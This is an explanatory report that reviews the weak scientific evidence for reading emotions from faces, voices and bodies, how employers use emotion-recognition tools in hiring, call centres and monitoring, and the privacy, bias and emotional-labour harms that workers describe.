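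Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during an emotion; researchers had instead shown them photographs. Between 1969 and 1975, Ekman and others asked people in the South Pacific to match posed faces to a short list of emotion words or stories, and participants mostly chose the expected match. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023) recounts how critics in the 2010s began to question such studies for sampling so few cultures. Later studies covered more places, often with less restrictive tasks, and most found much less agreement. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp, which stands for fear in Ekman's scheme, as a sign that the person means to attack.

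The label people choose for a face depends on the answers they are offered. If the only options for a scowling face are six emotion words, most people choose "angry". People given stories about other states judged scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". In one study, people in several countries described faces in their own words and languages. They gave the expected word, or a synonym, in 49 per cent of answers for a smiling face, 40 per cent for a scowl and 25 per cent for the wrinkled nose of disgust. Software with a fixed list of emotions is limited in the same way as people choosing from six words.

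The review concludes that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, and that the products on sale detect "facial movements, not emotional expressions". The preamble to the EU AI Act lists the same shortcomings of reliability, specificity and generalisability. The review holds that faces do carry meaning, but that this meaning depends heavily on context. A later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, found that even actors varied in how they portrayed the same emotion.

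The 22 per cent may understate how often people scowl in a real quarrel, because a film clip in a laboratory may provoke only mild emotions, and a mildly irritated person has little reason to scowl. But the children's 16 per cent came from real quarrels.

### How often a scowl means anger

The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose a camera samples an agent's face and she is angry in 5 per cent of those moments. She scowls in 30 per cent of the angry ones, slightly more than the 25 per cent or so that Barrett gives as the average. She also scowls in 10 per cent of the other moments, because she is concentrating or can't read something on the screen. In 1,000 moments this gives:

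| | Scowl | No scowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The software flags 110 scowls as anger and is right about 15 of them, or roughly 14 per cent. It also misses 35 of the 50 angry moments. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.14$$

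The scowl raises the chance of anger from 5 per cent to 14, but a supervisor who assumes anger at each flag will still be wrong roughly six times in seven.

Even if the agent scowled in every angry moment, only 34 per cent of the flags would be right, because the 95 stray scowls would remain. Reducing only the stray scowls, from 10 per cent of the other moments to 2 per cent, would bring the figure to 44 per cent. If she were instead angry in 20 per cent of moments, 43 per cent of the flags would be right. A buyer would therefore most want to know the specificity, which most studies leave out.

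The illustration so far assumes that software detects scowls perfectly, but real software makes mistakes at that step too. In a 2017 contest on everyday pictures, according to Barrett and colleagues, programs that detect individual facial movements matched expert coders with an accuracy below 83 per cent. Suppose the agent's software catches 90 per cent of her scowls and wrongly detects a scowl in 10 per cent of the moments without one. It then flags 188 moments, and she is angry in 17 of them, or 9 per cent.

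### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose pooled data supplied the review's figures, published a final version two years later in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They found that the complete predicted face accompanied the emotion at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 when partial faces were included. The strength of the feeling correlated with the strength of the face at 0.30, and the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted faces.

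In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that an association of this size is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects in that field and in personality research. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies comparing the same person at different times out of their main analyses and did not count amusement as happiness.

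A correlation of 0.30 between feeling and facial expression is respectable evidence that emotion has something to do with the face, but it is a poor basis for judging one person. Its square, 0.09, means that the feeling accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the face. Some of the weakness comes from measurement error. If the rating of the feeling and the coding of the face each had a reliability of 0.7 (where 1 means no random error), a true correlation of 0.44 would show up as 0.31. The higher figure is of little use to an employer, whose software also has to work with noisy measurements.

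The complaint about comparing people with themselves is stronger. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) studied competitive tennis matches and found that, within the same player, positive feelings and positive expressions had a correlation of 0.58 after won points, while negative feelings and negative expressions had a correlation of 0.64 after lost points. Comparing each player with herself removes the differences between people who show a lot and people who show little. The result does not depend only on players' opinions of their own faces and gestures. For won points, each extra unit of positive feeling roughly doubled the odds that two independent coders would identify an expression.

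Tennis is a favourable case, though. The study separated good feelings from bad ones, which is easier than separating anger from disgust, and tennis players aren't paid to sound pleasant after losing a point. Software using this method would also need each worker to report regularly how she felt, so that it could learn her habits. A worker who knows that her employer will use those reports has good reason not to be fully honest in them.

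### Regularities across countries

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and their colleagues have made the best case that facial expressions follow a pattern worldwide. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), they used neural networks to look for 16 expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and 70 per cent of that pattern held across 12 regions. The study used much more data than any laboratory study has had, and the data came from real life rather than posed photographs. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its own expressions.

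However, the study measured the contexts in which expressions occur, not what people felt. Even if people smile at weddings all over the world, some of them may be unhappy, such as an uncle who dislikes the groom. Cowen later founded Hume AI, which sells software for reading expressions, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

Two 2024 studies by the same group come closer to measuring what people feel. In one of them, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos, and their reports distinguished at least 21 kinds of emotional experience. The researchers used the viewers' facial movements to predict the average experience that each video produced, with what they call "remarkable accuracy". Individual expressions varied a great deal, partly because individuals felt different things. The averages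 could be useful to a film studio that wants to know whether a scene is funny, but the study gives much less support to a manager who wants to know what one person feels at one moment.

The other study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked tens of thousands of people in six countries to imitate photographs of faces and say what their own expressions meant. A neural network found 28 dimensions of meaning in the results, and 63 per cent of the meaning carried over between countries. This goes beyond Ekman's six categories and answers the complaint that researchers test only a short list of emotions. But people were copying a face on request, so they reported what such a face means to them. The meta-analyses examine whether people make the face when they have the feeling.

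### Voice, body and context

Some vendors sell voice or body sensors as a way to avoid the problems with reading faces. It is reasonable to expect the voice to help, since the children in the family study raised their voices far more often than they scowled, and Keltner and Cordaro now treat the voice as one of the main channels of emotion. But the results so far are modest. Estimates from El-Tawil and colleagues' speech model agreed only weakly with speakers' own ratings of how pleasant they felt. The voice and face studies used different measures, so this does not prove that the voice does worse than the face, but it gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

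Bodily signals are a less reliable guide to emotion than they appear. Barrett and colleagues summarise meta-analyses covering hundreds of experiments, which found no consistent set of bodily changes for any emotion. Skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and it also rises in many other emotional states. Individual studies often report a pattern that distinguishes anger from fear, but later studies using the same methods and similar participants find a different one. Brain imaging has the same problem. A wristband can detect that a worker's body has reacted to something, but not whether the cause was a complaint, good news or climbing stairs.

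Emotion recognition from text is less well tested against what writers feel. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, describes a related study in which two OpenAI language models estimated people's personality traits from old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. The study measured personality, not emotion, and the models are old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do with a whole conversation.

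Using context is more promising, and both sides recommend it. In one experiment, people played a game of cooperation against a computer-generated character. They cooperated less when the character smiled after a selfish move than when it smiled after a generous one, although it followed the same strategy in both cases. Software that analyzes only the face would give both smiles the same label. Barrett and colleagues think that studying each person closely across many situations, and recording face, body and circumstances together, might eventually support the kind of diagnosis companies want.

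A model given the transcript of a call, the time of day and the agent's last ten calls would probably guess her mood better than a model given only camera footage. But much of the improvement might come from knowing how people usually feel after a customer has shouted at them. The software could make that guess without analysing the agent at all, and it would be wrong about an agent who doesn't mind being shouted at. Somebody would have to compare its guesses with what she felt to find out whether it had learned anything about her in particular. Using this context would also require the employer to collect much more information about her.

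### Felt emotion and perceived emotion

Agreement between annotators measures whether they read a face alike, and they can do so because they share a stereotype. Suppose an agent's brows sit low when her face is at rest. Five annotators watch a clip of her reading the small print of a contract, and all five label it "angry", although she is not. Five hundred more annotators would probably make the same mistake, and a system that learns to give that label would be scored as correct.

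Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, trace much of the confusion to researchers conflating three questions: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately observers identify the feeling, and how observers respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. Most experiments use posed faces and so can answer only the third question, because the person photographed had no feeling for observers to identify. When such a study reports that people "recognised" anger 80 per cent of the time, it means that their answers matched the instruction given to the poser.

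El-Tawil and colleagues' speech model predicted other people's ratings of valence better than the speakers' own ratings on the same set of monologues, with concordance correlation coefficients of 0.42 and 0.26 respectively. A vendor that tested only against other people's ratings could truthfully report the higher figure as a measure of performance.

Self-reports are an imperfect standard. Some people have alexithymia, a difficulty in putting their emotions into words, and others don't notice an emotion until later. According to Barrett and colleagues, scientists have no objective measure that distinguishes one emotion from another, so every test of a label compares one human judgement with another. This means researchers have no objective way to measure how accurately these systems identify feelings. The best available check is still to ask the person, which workplace products seldom do.

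The confidence score beside a label does not settle what the person feels. Inoshita (2026) treats the meaning of a clip as the full spread of labels that a whole population of annotators would give it in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*. Some of the uncertainty about that spread shrinks as more people label the clip, but some is real ambiguity that remains however many people take part. With five annotators and eight possible labels, the votes cannot show how ambiguous a single clip is. A system that reports "angry, 95 per cent" has not recovered that information, although its averages over many clips may still be sound. Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion should have the last word on it. However, the argument is about annotators' labels, and even a perfect record of what every stranger would say leaves open what the person felt.

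Annotators' standards also drift. In an experiment that the 2019 review describes, adults and schoolchildren sorted faces into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw many scowls became less likely to call a face upset, and those who saw many calm faces became more likely to. The same clip could therefore get a different label depending on what else was in the batch. Longer-term experience also affects these standards. Children who have suffered physical abuse need to see less of a scowl before they call it anger.

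### Which people the systems misread

A proper test of bias would check how well the labels match people's feelings in each group, which is difficult without a measure of what people feel. Most studies compare only the labels across groups. All the studies described here date from before 2025, so their findings about particular products are historical.

The best-known study on race, Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), tested two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's, on 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's software rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles widened. A Black employee would have had to smile more to get the same score as a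 white colleague. The players were all men, so the study cannot show how either product rated women, or whether gender and race compound each other.

The evidence on cultural differences is more about faces than about software. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), participants first copied photographs of the standard expressions, then showed how they would look in emotional situations described to them. They could copy all the faces, but in the described situations only happiness and surprise clearly matched the standard expressions. The 2024 study of reactions to videos also found that many expressions in Japan were subtler than those in North America and Europe. A system trained on Western faces would probably label more members of a Japanese team "neutral", and an employer might read that as a lack of enthusiasm.

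The most useful evidence on disability concerns people born blind. A review of 21 studies from 1932 to 2015 found that their spontaneous facial expressions during emotions resemble those of sighted people, and match the standard expressions just as poorly. Their posed expressions differ, because they have never seen a facial expression. A video interview that rewards an enthusiastic face is partly a test of posing, so it is likely to lower their scores for reasons unrelated to how keen they are. Blind people also tend to move their heads and eyes in unusual ways to hear better, which can reveal their blindness to annotators and influence how annotators judge their expressions.

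Neurodivergent workers face a similar problem. For *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (2016), Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to pose emotions and had both groups judge the expressions. Both groups found the autistic participants' expressions harder to recognise. Since autistic judges did no better, there seems to be no shared autistic style that a developer could add to the training data. A system may need to learn each person's expressions separately.

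Developers usually measure accuracy by how often the software agrees with human annotators, so more accurate software would not necessarily remove any of these errors. If annotators tend to read Black men's faces as angry, or a blind applicant's as bored, a system that makes the same errors scores higher than one that does not, and the usual test would not reveal them.

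## Which tools employers use and what they do with the scores

How much a wrong emotion label harms a worker depends partly on the kind of tool that produced it and who sees the output. HCAMag's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?* reports that emotion recognition is most common in call centres, trucking and fast food, and is now spreading to offices.

### Calls

Call centres already record their calls, so employers can add emotion recognition without installing cameras or asking anyone to wear a sensor. MetLife's use of Cogito is one example. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Andalibi, Interactions, 2025) describes another, CallFinder, which analyses the emotions of both agent and customer and is marketed as improving the call for both. Employers use the scores from similar software differently. MetLife uses them for coaching, while some of the British call centres described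 earlier link them to variable pay.

### Video interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software that records job applicants as they answer set questions on camera and scores the recordings for the employer. It used to analyse faces as well as words. A rights group filed a federal complaint accusing the company of unfair and deceptive practices, and SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* describes growing pressure from academics, technology ethicists and regulators. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying it added little to the predictions the company could already make from language. It continued to score what applicants said. If HireVue was right, applicants had risked having their faces misread for almost no gain in accuracy.

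Other vendors still score faces. Imentiv AI, a start-up in Cupertino, offers to read candidates' emotions from their expressions and tone of voice, according to The Irish Times.

Such vendors are hard to count because many avoid the word "emotion". Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, first searched Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, for terms such as "emotion recognition". The search missed companies they already knew to be in the business, such as Retorio, which called its product "behavioral analytics AI". So they listed every human-resources software vendor they could find on Crunchbase and three software-review sites, 3,195 in all, and four of the researchers checked the vendors' websites by hand between May and July 2021. They kept the 229 vendors, about 7 per cent, whose sites offered to inform hiring decisions and mentioned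 inferring candidates' emotions or related states.

These sites most prominently promised accuracy. ZappyHire claimed that its video interviews, which analyse "personal traits", would improve an employer's hiring accuracy by 72 per cent. Vendors also offered to identify which candidates would fit the organisation and which were being authentic. Many called the process objective, meaning that the software puts every candidate through the same procedure, but a uniform procedure can still measure the wrong thing.

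The researchers conclude that the vendors use pseudoscientific methods and make unfair and deceptive claims about them. They argue that the software assigns each candidate an "affective value", a measure of how desirable the candidate's emotions are to an employer, who buys labour on that basis. They present this as an interpretation. They chose not to calculate how often two readers of the same site agreed, and they cannot be sure that all 229 products use emotion recognition. Their sample shows what vendors were advertising in English in 2021, but not how many employers bought the products.

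### Meetings and messages

MorphCast analyses video meetings as they happen and has a Zoom extension. Aware monitors Slack messages. IBM's *The workplace learns to feel* reports that companies are testing AI that flags stress, frustration and disengagement before anyone mentions them.

Who sees the results depends partly on why the employer bought the software. In their interview study of workers, Roemmich and colleagues describe analytics programs that combine messages with data from wearable sensors, eye trackers, social media and location records. Some show the results to supervisors and heads of department. Security teams may use emotion labels to look for employees who could be a threat, and they usually restrict access more tightly. An angry message about a manager could become a data point in a morale chart or bring its writer to the attention of security staff.

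### Cameras, badges and headsets

*AI Is Reading Your Emotions… at Work*, by the consultancy Korn Ferry, describes a parent who takes a call from her child's teacher as she arrives at the office. Facial analysis labels her anxious, and her manager receives an alert suggesting a conversation. Korn Ferry names neither the employer nor the product, and Ascott (2026), in *AI Emotion Tracking Is Taking Employee Monitoring Into Its Most Personal Territory*, calls this a scenario. The story shows how such an alert would work, but it is not evidence that any employer has sent one.

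Zenus, by contrast, has a working camera system. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that its engineers trained it on facial expressions labeled by emotion, and that the company checked it partly by asking people how they felt when the camera took their picture. Asking people is the right way to check, but the company ran the test itself. Zenus also says the system works on people wearing masks, hats and sunglasses, which would be surprising because other systems have trouble with covered faces.

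Personnel Today reported in 2024 that eight British railway stations were trialling cameras that could identify agitated or distressed passengers. The trial was about passengers, but people who work in the stations spend far longer in front of the cameras than passengers do.

A report for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, found that wearable devices were starting to let companies monitor mood, heart rate, eye movements and temperature. If linked to other management software, the devices could compare these readings with sickness records. SHRM's *Watching the Workers* describes "sociometric" badges that record where employees go, whom they talk to, their posture and their tone of voice. In it, Brian Kropp of Gartner, a research and advisory firm, suggested that the badges could teach managers to sound more confident.

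Headsets that record brain activity are the most intrusive of these tools. The South China Morning Post reported in 2018 that Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, a Chinese manufacturer, had production workers wear caps with brainwave sensors, and that managers used the data to adjust the pace of work. Brainwave signals are already noisy, and workers' movement and sweat make them noisier.

### What inventors propose

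Patent applications describe tools in more detail than advertising does, because applicants have to explain how an invention works and what it is for. In December 2020, Boyd and Andalibi (2023, *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*) searched American applications for computing inventions whose abstracts contained words such as "emotion", "mood" or "mental health". They found 1,163 and discarded 284 that did not automate the analysis of emotion. Of the remaining 879, they kept the 86 that gave at least one example of using the technology on workers or job applicants.

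Written text was the most common input, in 40 of the 86 applications, followed by speech in 37 and images of faces in 25. In 36 applications the system would produce a chart or report, and in 24 it would give the monitored worker a recommendation. In 19, the applicants expected employers to use the output in performance evaluations. One of these applicants suggested "laying-off underperforming employees" and promoting those with a positive attitude towards customers. Nearly half of the applications did not describe any training data.

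Some proposed systems could harm workers even when they label emotions correctly. One would record which call-centre agents are good with angry callers and send those agents more of them. Another would play music or video to calm factory workers whose faces looked angry. If the software tends to misread Black workers' faces as angry, as some commercial products have done, it would interrupt them more often than their colleagues.

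Boyd and Andalibi conclude that the patent applicants mostly treat the software's estimate as the worker's true inner state. They also point out that employers may never use many of the inventions. Applicants write broadly to keep rivals out, so the inputs they list may not be used in any product. One listed weather data, purchase history and criminal records.

In August 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that Meta had patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions from recordings of their voice and surroundings. A Financial Times column, which The Irish Times reprinted, mentioned three other patent filings from the previous few years. Microsoft's was for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon's for tracking emotions through the voice, and Nvidia's for inferring emotions from audio. Of the four, only Microsoft's is plainly about work as the column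 describes them. The column notes that most patents never become products, and it reports no sale of any of these inventions to employers.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their own software, would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost the feature at once, and existing customers had until June 2023. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, privacy concerns, and doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and groups of people. Barrett and her colleagues had raised much the same scientific doubts in 2019. Other companies, such as MorphCast and Imentiv AI, still offer to analyse faces. The column gives no precise date for Microsoft's meeting patent, which may be older than the withdrawal, so the patent is weak evidence that the company has changed its mind.

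### How common the practice is

Most of the figures cited for the use of emotion recognition at work trace back to Gartner. The table shows what each one measures.

| Claim | Apparent origin | What it counted | About emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of large US employers use emotion AI | Gartner survey of 239 large corporations, before the pandemic | "Nontraditional" monitoring of any kind | No |
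| Half of US employers will use it by 2024 | Gartner paper, 2021 | Nothing, because it was a forecast | Yes |
| Nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor staff | Gartner, study not named | Monitoring in some form | No |
| 69% of workers say their employer monitors them | Gartner report, September 2025 | Monitoring in general, as reported by workers | No |

The claim about large employers appeared in Andalibi's article for The Conversation in March 2024. *Workplace Emotion-Tracking AI Raises Privacy and Discrimination Concerns* (2024), an AI-generated summary in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) public database of AI incidents, repeats the claim as fact. In the copy of the article on Phys.org, Andalibi (2024), *Emotion-tracking AI on the job*, the links for the passage containing the claim include a Gartner page about the future of employee monitoring.

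Cifolelli reports in *The Explosion of Employee Monitoring Technology* that more than half of the corporations Gartner surveyed were using methods such as analysing the text of emails, tracking who met whom, gathering biometric data or studying how staff used their workspace. Employers could use some of this data for emotion recognition, but the survey did not count those that did. The figure of one half is also uncertain. Kropp told SHRM that the share was 46 per cent in 2018, up from 30 per cent in 2015, and that most companies were not yet acting on what they collected. The claim that half of large employers use emotion AI therefore looks like a misreading of a survey about employee monitoring more broadly.

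Gartner's forecast for 2024 does concern emotion. It comes from the company's "Maverick" research, a series for unconventional ideas. Nobody seems to have checked whether it came true.

The column that gave the two-thirds figure discussed monitoring that ranges from location tracking and keystroke logging to screenshots and message analysis. IT Brew's *When monitoring employees, be ready to answer* (2026) reports Gartner's more recent figure of 69 per cent, which is a share of workers, not companies. Only 35 per cent of those workers said that their employer examined what they did on work devices. Another survey, in ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control*, found that about a quarter of staff at large firms were tracked, compared with only 8 per cent at the smallest. The gap between the two surveys suggests that they define monitoring differently, and workers can report only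 the monitoring they know about. Neither survey gives much information about monitoring emotion. Gartner's *How Employee Productivity Monitoring Has Evolved* (2022) lists electronic communications, social media, location and time spent on tasks as data that monitoring tools collect, but does not list emotion.

Market forecasts are no better guide. Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues cite a forecast of $43.3 billion by 2024. Korn Ferry cites one of $9 billion by 2030, up from less than $3 billion today. Interactions cites one of $446.6 billion by 2032, from the market-research company Global Market Insights. The forecasters were probably counting different things. If they weren't, and the market is worth less than $3 billion today, the first forecast was at least 14 times too high. These numbers help to sell market reports and attract investors, so they should be treated like any other vendor's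 claim.

### The employers' case and the evidence for it

Ani Huang of the CHRO Association, which represents the heads of human resources at large companies, told HCAMag that AI is "a new tool for an existing practice". Supporters of the tools promise safer work, less burnout, better service and more consistent hiring.

Safety is the strongest reason for using these tools, because the system looks for something fairly specific and the response is usually a warning. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* says that measuring fatigue can help to reduce accidents. Korn Ferry suggests that the same approach could detect distracted workers in factories and warehouses. But the fact that a drowsiness alarm can prevent a lorry crash is not a reason to score the driver's mood.

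The case on burnout is much weaker. A tool meant to find exhausted workers has to identify them accurately, but Roemmich and colleagues describe an independent study that used leading methods to infer workers' emotions and found that the labels did not match the workers' own reports. Boyd and Andalibi add that giving the software more context did not solve the problem. A 2024 Finnish case study, as summarised by longform.social, found that workplace emotion tracking tended to undermine wellbeing more than support it, and that labels such as "stressed" and "engaged" did not faithfully reflect how people felt. It covers a single case and the summary is second-hand, so it should not carry much weight alone.

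MetLife credited Cogito with a 13 per cent rise in customer satisfaction, but this is the company's own figure. Testing whether the software caused the rise would require comparing agents who had it with similar agents who did not, preferably chosen at random. A third group could get plain reminders about speed and interruptions, with no emotion labels, because reminders of that kind may have caused most of the rise.

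Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which employers described the interviewer's own emotional experience as the most important factor in judging a candidate. Interviewers tended to choose people who excited them and whom they expected to become friends with. Software that ignores these feelings could be fairer than human interviewers, but only if its scores predict who will do the job well. The same paper describes an earlier study, which found that vendors of automated assessments were vague about whether and how they had validated their models. Andalibi also reports on interviews with 14 job seekers who had been through automated interviews. The only thing they appreciated was being able to record their answers from home at a convenient time, which does not require AI.

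Roemmich and colleagues say the claim that emotion recognition improves organisations' results is not scientifically well established, and Tech Brew came to a similar view in 2026. Monitoring may also make employees more likely to leave. IT Brew reported a Gartner finding that employees who felt "overmonitored" were up to 24 per cent less inclined to stay. However, the survey covered monitoring in general, and unhappy employees may be quicker to feel watched.

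Gartner advises employers to apply what they learn from monitoring to the workforce as a whole and not to punish individuals. That would remove some of the worst consequences of a wrong label, because no one's pay or job would depend on it. The software would then do roughly the same job as a staff survey, which has the advantage of asking people how they feel. Shanda Mints, who works on AI strategy at Korn Ferry, says emotion AI is currently just as subjective as surveys and online reviews.

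## How being monitored for emotion affects workers

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a social worker who accepted staff surveys because they let people choose what to tell their employer about how they feel. She did not want software to infer her feelings from her writing or her body's reactions. Most research on how emotion recognition affects workers relies on asking people what they think of it or how they would react, and only some of those people have experienced it at work.

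### What workers say about it

Americans object to emotion recognition at work more strongly than to several other kinds of monitoring. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 11,004 adults from December 2022. Respondents opposed using face recognition to analyse employees' expressions by 70 per cent to 9, but favoured using it to record attendance by 45 per cent to 35. They seem to have objected more to software interpreting employees' faces than to cameras in the workplace. Nearly three-quarters thought that face recognition at work would lead to misread expressions. Many respondents had probably never encountered such a system.

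*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, reports a smaller survey that gives more detail about the reasons. Andalibi summarised it in The Conversation. Of the 395 American adults surveyed, 289 came from a sample that matched the country by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from groups that the researchers thought were at greater risk: people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Respondents first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 imagined cases of their employer detecting their emotions from speech and text, or from images, for purposes such as diagnosing mental illness early. They then described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw for themselves.

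Although the scenarios suggested benefits and mentioned no risks, about 32 per cent of respondents saw no benefit. The table shows the benefits the others hoped for and what respondents feared.

| Hope | Share | Fear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support with health conditions | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Earlier detection of illness | 15.9% | Wrong readings that the employer believes | 36% |
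| Better management of work and workload | 15.4% | Unjust decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | Bias against marginalised groups | 15.9% |
| Less biased judgements | 3% | Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

These figures are the shares of respondents who raised each point in their own words. The scenarios had suggested similar benefits, which may have raised the figures for the hopes, but respondents raised the fears unprompted. A survey that listed the fears for people to tick would probably have found higher figures.

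The interviews by Roemmich and colleagues show in more detail how the harms can arise. In 2021, they spoke to 15 workers for about 90 minutes each, too few people to show how common any experience is. To avoid attracting only people who were already worried, they recruited workers based on their awareness of employer monitoring in general, not of emotion AI. Six knew that their employer used emotion AI. The others imagined that the cameras or other monitoring they already worked under could also detect their feelings.

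Interviewees complained mainly about privacy, even when they had nothing to hide. One teacher said that software might show she was happy in her work, but that nobody needed to know even that. Several interviewees compared emotion data to medical records.

### Emotional labour under a score

Many jobs require people to induce or suppress feelings to convey the emotion that the job calls for. A call-centre agent, for example, may have to stay cheerful with an abusive caller. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild named this "emotional labour" around 1980. Corvite and colleagues cite research that links it to burnout, stress and lower job satisfaction.

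Without software, a call-center agent told to "be friendly" decides how to do that, and the customer reacts. Emotion recognition software compares each call with what counts as positive in its training data, and the employer can set a target for the result. The agent then has to meet that target as well as satisfy the customer, and the two can conflict. A caller who is closing a dead parent's account would probably prefer a subdued voice, which the software might label "low energy".

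One of the six, a customer service representative, said that if the software found her not "perky enough" during a call, it sent her the prompt "we need you to smile more, you got this!" Another, a teacher, worked under a system that analysed her face and voice during remote lessons and fed the results into her performance metrics. She controlled her expression and lowered her voice so that the software would not infer that she was stressed or disagreed with a lesson plan. Her employer told teachers that they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired. She came to feel that she was not allowed to have negative emotions at work, even if she hid them.

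Other studies have had similar results. In Corvite and colleagues' survey, 7.6 per cent of respondents volunteered that they would change how they behaved or felt. One said she would fake a smile to fool the software. Another 3.5 per cent said they would refuse, for example by quitting. Andalibi reports in Interactions that job seekers who had been through automated interviews worried about having to display emotions that felt unnatural but that the system might rate highly.

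All of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of what they do or would do. These accounts are believable, and MetLife's head of global operations praised Cogito for changing people's behaviour. But none of these studies observed the same workers with and without the software, so they cannot show how much more people perform for a machine than for a supervisor.

If workers do perform for the software, its scores become less useful, because facial expressions are already a weak guide to feelings and smiling for the camera makes them weaker. This is a particular problem for employers who say they want to find staff in distress, since exhausted employees who fear for their jobs have the strongest reason to look cheerful.

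### Harm from wrong readings

A team lead at a factory told Roemmich and colleagues that people often think she is stoic or upset when she is happy. She accepted that software could prevent accidents by detecting fatigue, but her biggest fear was that it would misread her face as people do. If it labeled her "upset" month after month, her engagement rating could fall and a colleague could get the promotion instead. That harm would come from the error, so a more accurate system would prevent it.

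Some workers also fear that wrong readings will lead employers to intervene. One respondent to Corvite and colleagues' survey thought his employer might believe he was suicidal because a system had picked up a "weird facial expression". Another worried that a mistaken reading could put him in a psychiatric ward. Employers have a reason to act on such readings because, as Roemmich and colleagues point out, an employer who ignored a label of "angry" could be liable if the worker later became violent. Since some commercial systems have rated Black faces as angrier than white ones, Black workers could face more of these interventions.

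### Harm from right readings

Some harms would remain even if the software made no mistakes. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer monitored her emotions while she dealt with patients. The colleague often felt bad and had not told her employer she was pregnant. When the employer raised her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, she felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain them. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. The story is second-hand, and the employer might tell it differently, but by the aide's account the software was right about how the woman felt.

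Monitoring can also put pressure on workers regardless of what it detects. A call-centre representative said that he and his colleagues had to sign a consent form for camera tracking if they wanted to keep their jobs, and that one colleague left because of it. The staff complained about the system only face to face, so that the employer would have no digital record.

The same man described a colleague whose performance review combined emotion tracking from video with other data and suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied with the job. Managers began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". If the reading was wrong, the colleague suffered for an error. If it was right, the managers learned something the colleague had not chosen to tell them and held it against someone who may have been doing the job well.

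One interviewee, a manager, recalled dismissing a woman without cause and thought that emotion data could help employers "build a case" in such situations. Even inaccurate data would serve this purpose, because they would only have to look like evidence.

In The Conversation, Andalibi distinguishes the harm done by inaccurate readings of emotion from the harm done by accurate ones. Employers and vendors can reduce the first by improving accuracy, but this may increase the second, because a worker who now hides her irritation behind a pleasant voice could no longer do so. Accurate readings can also help workers. One respondent to the survey hoped that software would alert his employer when he was "overrun with work and burnt out", so that somebody would do something about it. Whether that happens depends on the employer. An employer who wants to lighten the load of exhausted staff can also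 ask them, although some will not admit to being exhausted.

### Who fares worst

Emotion recognition can add to the work of hiding a disability. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled American job seekers about automated video interviews, which nine of them had experienced. Some described "masking", which meant watching their gestures, adjusting their tone and rehearsing answers to seem non-disabled. One expected the software to mark them down for "autistic traits" such as a flat or unexpected tone and trouble looking at the camera. Another found eye contact painful on some days, and pointed out that a human interviewer could ask about it.

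The researchers showed participants a marketing video from HireVue and told them that such software analyses faces. HireVue had dropped facial analysis in 2021, so these reactions apply better to other vendors' products than to HireVue's. Masking also continues after someone is hired. A disabled respondent to Corvite and colleagues' survey expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" even when alone in the office, and to get less done as a result.

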